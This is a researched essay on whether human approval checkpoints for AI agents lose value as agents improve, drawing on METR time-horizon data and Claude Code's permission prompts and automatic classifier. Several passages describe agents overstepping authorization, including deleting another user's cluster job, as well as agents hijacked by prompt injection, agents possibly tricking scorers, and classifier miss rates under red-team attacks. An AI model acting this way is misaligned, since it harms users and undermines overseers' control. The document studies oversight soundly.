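# Whether human checkpoints lose value as AI agents become more reliable

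## What a human checkpoint does and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent told to fix a failing test will open files, edit them, run commands, read the results and continue until it finishes or something stops it. Anthropic's study of how people use its models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses much the same definition. An agent's actions change real files, accounts and machines. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), most production systems therefore include points where a person can inspect the work and stop it.

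*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a review point during a run, where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other human input. The term can also cover the review of finished work, which likewise waits for someone's decision. Every checkpoint takes someone's attention, but only some prevent harm. As agents make fewer errors, checkpoints prevent less harm but may take just as much attention, which is why some people suspect they are becoming a formality.

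### Kinds of checkpoint

At an approval gate, a single action runs only if a person allows it. The standard case is a coding agent that shows a command and waits for the user to accept it. In plan approval, the agent writes out what it intends to do, and a person accepts, changes or rejects the plan before work starts. Output review comes after the work. In software it usually takes the form of a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues read before it joins the main code. A user can also watch the agent and interrupt it, but unlike at a gate, actions then go ahead unless the user steps in. Developers can also use escalation, where the agent asks only under certain conditions, such as when an action touches sensitive data or can't be undone.

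Each checkpoint position gives the person different information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a command the agent has not yet written. Someone who is told about an irreversible action only after it happens has no control over it.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers talked most about reviewing output. They rarely watched an agent in real time, perhaps because they had already split their tasks into pieces small enough to test afterwards. Several took a good plan as a sign of good output, so an error in carrying out a sound plan could get past both the plan review and the output review. Users seem to watch more as they gain experience. Anthropic found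 that newcomers to Claude Code, its coding agent, interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, although experienced users also turn off step-by-step approval more often.

### What a checkpoint can do

The obvious function of a human checkpoint is to catch the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's engineering report *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two kinds. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user authorized. When one user asked an agent to cancel "my job", it searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A reviewer can stop that only by knowing whose job it was, which the command alone does not show.

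A checkpoint can also stop a hijacked agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows that text instead of the user. The chance of a bad action then depends on how often attackers try and how well they prepare, so a long record of safe work on material without planted instructions is weak evidence about that risk. Anthropic also lists a model pursuing a goal of its own as a source of dangerous actions. The company tests for this but had not seen it in practice when it wrote its report.

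Many stops have little to do with error. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of half a million completed Claude Code turns by the reason the agent stopped. In 35% of cases the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it asked for approval. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections. At such moments the person tells the agent what they want, which it may have no other way to learn. A better agent may guess unstated preferences well, but it does not learn them just by making fewer errors.

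Checkpoints also measure how often the agent errs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proposes that reviewers log four outcomes: an error they corrected, an error they accepted, a correct output they needlessly changed, and an ambiguity they passed on. Such a log could later justify removing the checkpoint, but it has to be long. If reviewers find no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 error-free cases, and more when the cases resemble each other, as invoices from one supplier do. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer finds every error; a reviewer who finds only half of them will record half the true rate.

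### The value of one checkpoint

Take a single checkpoint before a single action. Let p be the chance that the action is bad, d the catch rate (the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops) and L the loss that a stop averts. Let f be the false-alarm rate (the share of sound actions that the reviewer wrongly stops), S the cost of one wrong stop and c the cost of the review. With probability p the reviewer meets a bad action and saves d·L on average. With probability 1 − p the action is sound, and the reviewer wastes f·S on average. The cost c falls due either way. The expected value of the checkpoint is therefore

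V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·S − c

Setting V to zero gives the break-even error rate, below which the checkpoint costs more than it saves. In general it is (c + f·S)/(d·L + f·S). For a reviewer who never raises a false alarm, f = 0 and it reduces to

p* = c/(d·L)

Lonkar derives a similar condition, in which review is worthwhile only when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that a field is correct and r is the chance that it is still wrong after review. If r = p·(1 − d), this is equivalent to p > p*. But r can also include errors that the reviewer introduces, which do not disappear as the machine improves. A reviewer who leaves 1 field in 100 wrong cannot improve on a system that errs in 1 field in 200, even if c = 0. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for this in its rule for sending cases to people, which penalizes both a reviewer's misses and false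 alarms.

Suppose a review takes ten seconds and the reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, so c = $0.25. This example leaves out false alarms.

| Chance of a bad action (p) | Catch rate (d) | Loss averted (L) | Value of the gate (V) | Break-even rate (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | +$4.75 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | $20 | −$0.24 | 1 in 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | +$0.25 | 1 in 20,000 |
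| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 | −$0.15 | 1 in 4,000 |

With $10,000 at stake, the checkpoint is worth about $4.75 each time it is used. With $20 at stake, the same checkpoint on the same agent loses money. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, the checkpoint still saves slightly more than it costs when $10,000 is at stake, but it loses money if the reviewer also catches only one bad action in ten instead of one in two.

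Even a low rate of false alarms can make review lose money, because nearly all actions are sound. In the third row, if the reviewer wrongly stops 1 in 100 sound actions, at $30 each, the average cost of a review rises by 30 cents and a gain of 25 cents becomes a loss of 5 cents.

The break-even rate, p*, also determines how much evidence it takes to drop a gate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on whether AI saves time, puts the requirement at about 3/p* clean audits. That is 120 audits for the $20 action and 60,000 for the $10,000 action at a catch rate of one half, so the gates with the most at stake also need the most evidence before they can be dropped.

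### Why a falling error rate does not settle the question

d, L and c do not stay constant as p falls. If they did, every checkpoint would eventually fall below break-even. The catch rate, d, may well fall along with p. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more through rarity alone. Observers see as well as before but require more evidence before they report a target, so false alarms usually fall too. If the catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, the break-even error rate rises by half. None of these tasks involved AI agents, and "rare" in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled meant 1 to 30% of trials, far above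 1 in 10,000.

Some of the decline in checking is sensible. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding a defect rises with the time spent checking, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and leads to ten hours of lost time if it gets out. The best policy is then to check for about twelve minutes when 10% of drafts are defective, for less than one minute when 1% are, and not at all below 0.85%. As the agent improves toward that threshold, the work takes less time, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with a defect.

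A checkpoint can fail when the reviewer trusts the agent more than its reliability warrants. Lijo had an AI model check AI-written briefs against company filings, and told it that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. That reviewer was a model with explicit costs in its prompt, and people may behave differently, but what they report is not reassuring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and time pressure, although time pressure has no bearing on whether an action is bad. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described skimming summaries and approving commands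 without examining them.

Over a longer period, the reviewer may also lose the skill to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, citing decades of research on automation, including Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less able its operator is to take over. Their position paper doesn't measure this decline in people who review agents, but if they are right, d falls even for reviewers who are trying.

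*READY or Not* (2026) tested rules for deploying agents in companies. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. A firm that must reach a fixed level of reliability needs more reviews when each one achieves less. A firm that minimizes expected cost should instead use fewer, because in the formula a worse reviewer makes a checkpoint worth less. Measured catch rates, such as those for the automatic check in Claude Code, therefore matter as much as the agent's own error rate.

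L rises when people give agents access to production databases and payment accounts, and falls when designers make actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution for that purpose. L includes only the loss that a stop averts, so it is small for an error that someone can easily undo later, however bad the error looks at first.

Ten seconds is about right for c when someone glances at one command, but far too low when they review a week's work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking may limit deployment more than the frequency of error does. A tool that extracts fields from documents is worth using even if people review everything, because checking a field takes much less work than producing it. When the work depends heavily on judgment, checking a decision takes nearly as much work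 as making it.

The calculation changes again for longer runs. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad action is about 9.5%. A person who approves every action, at ten seconds each, spends almost three hours. A person who reviews only the result makes one decision but has to check much more work at once to find a fault. Errors may not be independent, since an agent builds on its own earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If harm doesn't grow this way, the lowest-cost policy is to review everything or nothing. In the book's illustration, where harm does grow and is about a third of the review cost, the lowest-cost policy is to review roughly a fifth of actions.

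### Three candidate answers

The question has three proposed answers, and more than one can be right within the same run. One may apply to a $20 action and another to a $10,000 action.

One answer is that checkpoints become pure overhead. As p approaches zero, V approaches −(f·S + c), which is a loss. Long series of independent audits with error rates below break-even would support this answer, and so would cases in which an organization stopped its reviews and harm did not rise. Cases in which reviewers wrongly overruled the agent would be stronger evidence, because then even review that took no time or money would do damage. A high approval rate would not be enough, because it is equally consistent with an excellent agent and an inattentive reviewer.

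Another answer is that checkpoints stay essential for rare, costly errors. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Suppose that 8 actions in the run of 1,000 could each cause a $10,000 loss, the others could each cause a $20 loss, and reviewers catch half of all bad actions. Gating all 1,000 costs $250 and prevents about $5 in expected losses, while gating only the eight costs $2 and prevents $4. A real disaster supports this answer if a gate would have put the damaging action in front of someone able to recognize it. A disaster that happened without a gate shows that the loss (L) is large, but not how often a reviewer would catch such an action (d). If a person approved the action, the disaster is evidence against the answer.

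The remaining answer is that checkpoints move to fewer, higher-level decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so they should decide at set points according to risk and reversibility, and relax approval as an agent demonstrates reliability. Anthropic likewise argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. This answer would be supported if agents worked for longer between human decisions, and the remaining decisions changed the outcome more often for each minute of attention. Experiments on how often users should check an agent are directly relevant. Serious errors in execution that no plan would have revealed would count against it, as would operators supervising so many agents at once that they only glance at even the few remaining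 decisions.

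## How much more reliable agents became from 2023 to 2026

A checkpoint's value depends heavily on p, the chance that the agent does something bad, so it matters how fast p has fallen. The closest thing to a long public record comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed, rather than p itself. On software tasks, the horizon grew from about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its series in May 2026. The chance of failure on a task of fixed length fell much less than that growth suggests.

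### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times human contractors on the tasks it gives to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they get roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. If a task has no usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the suite's 228 tasks rely on such estimates.

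The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the length at which the agent succeeds with any chosen probability p (here the chance of success, not of a bad action):

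p-horizon = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket is 1/4. An agent with a large β completes nearly all tasks shorter than h and almost none longer than h, while one with a small β fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones.

A time horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon is not evidence that someone can leave the agent alone for 16 hours. METR's own procedure also includes a form of output review. Staff and software flag runs in which the agent may have tricked the scorer without doing the task, and several people check the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

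### The series from GPT-4 to late 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. METR later enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured some models. GPT-5's horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

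By then, few tasks remained that the best agents failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March Cotra already thought the 2026 forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview followed with an estimate of "at least" 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

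METR therefore relied on other evidence for newer models. Its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) was based mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. On 20 November 2026, it updated its time-horizon series with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year.

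The speed of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% once the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

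Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same improvement. They refitted the results of 26 AI models, allowing any relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, provided that longer tasks were never easier. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily below and above that range. An agent that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A good part of the progress from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

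### What the 50% figure says about leaving an agent unchecked

Work that is wrong half the time still needs review. To decide whether to drop a checkpoint, a user needs to know how long a task the agent can complete 99% or 99.9% of the time, which METR doesn't report. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human completion times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also skew the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends.

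The formula lets us extrapolate the 99% horizon from the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted in another LessWrong post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Then 25 = 137·(1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.81, and the 99% horizon is 137·(1/99)^(1/0.81), or about half a minute. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, using METR's first published figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GPT-5's figures come from the older suite, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

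| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | Success on a one-hour task, from the curve | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 37 s | 0.80 | 9% | under 1 s |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 66% | 29 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.53 | 80% | 9 s |

From the first row to the last, the 50% horizon grew about 250-fold, while the failure rate on a one-hour task fell from 91% to 20%, a factor of less than five. That is a big change for anyone who delegates such tasks, but p in the checkpoint formula follows the failure rate, not the horizon.

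The extrapolated figures in the last column are of little use. Opus 4.6 is plainly the better agent, yet its implied 99% horizon is shorter than GPT-5's. METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices explains why. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. After correcting a mistake that had flattened all the curves, METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. It then counted every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Those two figures imply a 99% horizon of almost four minutes instead of a few seconds. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised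 their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the published 80% figures may be too low.

More careful curve-fitting can't make up for a shortage of data. A full METR evaluation has about 1,000 runs. If an agent passed every one and the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.3%. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the real bound is higher. In the earlier example, it would take 60,000 clean audits to justify removing the $10,000 approval gate.

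Failing a task is also different from taking a harmful action. An agent that gives up or returns a function with a bug fails without harming anyone, and if the scorer looks only at the result, an agent can pass even though it deleted something it shouldn't have. Time horizons are therefore more relevant to output review, where a reviewer checks whether the work is right, than to approval gates for dangerous commands.

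For output review, the curve gives a rough idea of how fast reliability improves. The odds that an agent with horizon h fails a task of length t are (t/h)^β, so with β at 0.8, a tenfold longer horizon cuts the odds of failure on a given task to about a sixth. If the horizon keeps growing tenfold a year and β stays at 0.8, an agent that now fails a certain task 20% of the time would need about three years to get down to one failure in 1,000 attempts. Opus 4.6's lower β would lengthen that estimate, and a fit that excludes freak failures on easy tasks would shorten it.

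People fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, also on LessWrong, compares the agents with METR's human testers. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. The testers' fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. METR considers this a weak baseline because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. Still, an agent that fails half the time may do no worse than the person who would otherwise have done the work. Whether review helps then depends on how much easier it is to spot a wrong answer than to produce a right one.

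### Does the chance of failure stay constant during a task?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If a long task is a chain of small steps, and failure at any step ruins the whole, an agent might fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

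P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. Under this half-life model, the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. For GPT-5, that gives 44 minutes and 2 minutes.

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR's fit gave 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the model predicts 4 hours 40 minutes, and METR's first fit gave 1 hour 3 minutes. Both agents fail short tasks more often than their half-life implies and complete more of the very long ones. METR's March analysis also tried a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall over time, and it predicted results on held-out tasks about as well as the logistic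 curve did. The Weibull curve gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Ord's model is the case k = 1. The published 50% and 80% horizons give a k of about 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.43 for Opus 4.6. A k below 1 implies that an agent's failure rate falls the longer it works.

An agent's failure rate probably doesn't fall as it works through a task, so this isn't a good reason to check early and then leave the agent alone. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average of the decay curves is then exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. A more uneven spread gives a β below 1. The overall failure rate appears to fall only because agents fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still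 running are easier. Ord's model can therefore be right about each task even if it doesn't fit the combined results.

GPT-5's results on repeated runs suggest large differences between tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to estimate the failure rate within a task from METR's public data on tens of thousands of runs. The estimate depends on several assumptions, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The paper also leaves open whether the first hour of an eight-hour task resembles a one-hour task. The public data don't settle whether agents fail at a steady rate during a task.

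The answer affects where checkpoints should go. If one steady rate held for all tasks, it would make sense to check every run at regular intervals, and the only question would be how far apart, which a later experiment addresses. When most of the variation lies between tasks, regular checks waste attention on the third of tasks that GPT-5 always completes, and may come too late to save much on the third it never completes. A user would gain more by learning which kinds of task belong in each group and deciding on checkpoints before the run starts.

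### Consistency improved more slowly than average success

That kind of sorting works only if an agent behaves the same way from one run to the next. Two agents can have the same average success rate, which is what most benchmarks report, and still differ in consistency. One might always complete the same 80% of its tasks and always fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. A single trial of the first agent shows whether a task is safe to delegate to it. After a successful trial of the second, the next attempt still has a 20% chance of failing, and the chance of five successes in a row is only 33%.

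In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton split reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changes in the conditions or the wording of a request, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are. They defined twelve measures across the four parts and applied them to 14 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant questions and one of simulated customer service. Average success rose steadily from older models to newer ones, but reliability improved only a little, and agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time.

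The study covers only two benchmarks and, because it came out in February 2026, none of the stronger models released since. Its distinction still matters for checkpoints. An organization that audits an agent on last month's invoices and then drops the review is relying on consistency and robustness, the qualities that lagged. Escalation depends on predictability. If an agent's confidence drops when it is about to fail, the user can have it ask for help only in those cases. If the agent gives no such warning, the user has to check everything or accept the losses.

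### Work that a program cannot score

METR's original tasks are all self-contained and well specified so that a program can score them. Most professional work instead depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular codebase or client, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. METR's original time-horizon paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Software maintainers who review agents' code have found the same gap, as the section on pull requests describes.

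The gap may be widening, because developers can train models most easily on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for a speed-up in several measures of progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics. The group warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

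METR tested such tasks in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment that matters in research, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as a good answer. They also resemble what a person does at a higher-level checkpoint, such as deciding whether a plan is worth carrying out. If agents remain weaker at such judgment than at execution, plan approval should keep its value longer than approval of individual commands, although two tasks are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

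Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. Naam estimated the METR horizons of the companies' models from Epoch AI's capability index. At 80% success, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and some internal tasks may have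 been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. But even if Naam overstates the gap tenfold, someone who used the benchmark horizon to decide which work at such a company could go without output review would skip many reviews still worth doing.

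## Claude Code's permission prompts and the automatic check that replaced them

Human approval can lose its value even if the agent never improves, because the person approving may stop checking the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case. By default, it used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August they approved 97%. That month, Anthropic made an automatic check the default, and a second AI model now makes most of the decisions that users used to make.

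### Why users stopped reading the prompts

Approval fatigue is when reviewers pay less attention as similar requests pile up. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool.

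The content of the prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves everything in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products are raw one-line commands like this, which give the user very little information.

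Many users had already bypassed some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules allowed any command, and many more allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The same users could still be critical, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

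Users also turn off the prompts more often as they gain experience. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

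That may be right, but higher interruption rates are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. An agent that no longer pauses for permission may work longer before a turn ends, which gives the user more time to interrupt it. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and none of the five most common reasons for interrupting was specifically about danger. The study also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may not be typical. Some of their trust was probably deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

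### How the automatic check works

Users who tired of the prompts originally had two ways out. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that someone has to configure for each new capability, or they could turn off every prompt and have no protection. In March 2026 Anthropic described a third option, auto mode, which handles an action in up to four steps:

1. Claude Code allows actions on a fixed list, such as reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It also follows the user's own narrow rules but suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script.
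2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that answers yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If this fast filter objects, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before it decides.
4. If the model still objects, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and returns the decision to the human.

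The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Other companies chose similar designs. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes the same two stages in Qwen Code, while the checker in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool results.

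Anthropic published these error rates for the March version:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare bad actions are. If 100 of 100,000 actions are bad, the filter alone would miss about seven of them and block about 8,500 sound ones. With the second look, the check would miss 17 and block about 400. It would let through ten more bad actions but avoid roughly 8,100 false alarms, each of which would have made the agent retry at least once.

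The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. It also can't show whether people do better than the automatic check, because people caught every one of these actions at some point.

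In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits in every version it tried. The company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who had been carefully approving every action.

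Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, later tested the classifier by planting synthetic attacks in real coding sessions, and showed Anthropic which ones got through. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on real traffic could be quite different.

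Anthropic's evidence from the software company Gusto is less persuasive, because false alarms alone could account for it. About 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May had included a block, which Anthropic offered as a sign that the check was useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

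On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Business customers on other plans still had to turn it on. The product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists auto mode as the default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

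The main evidence for the switch was a controlled experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

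The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

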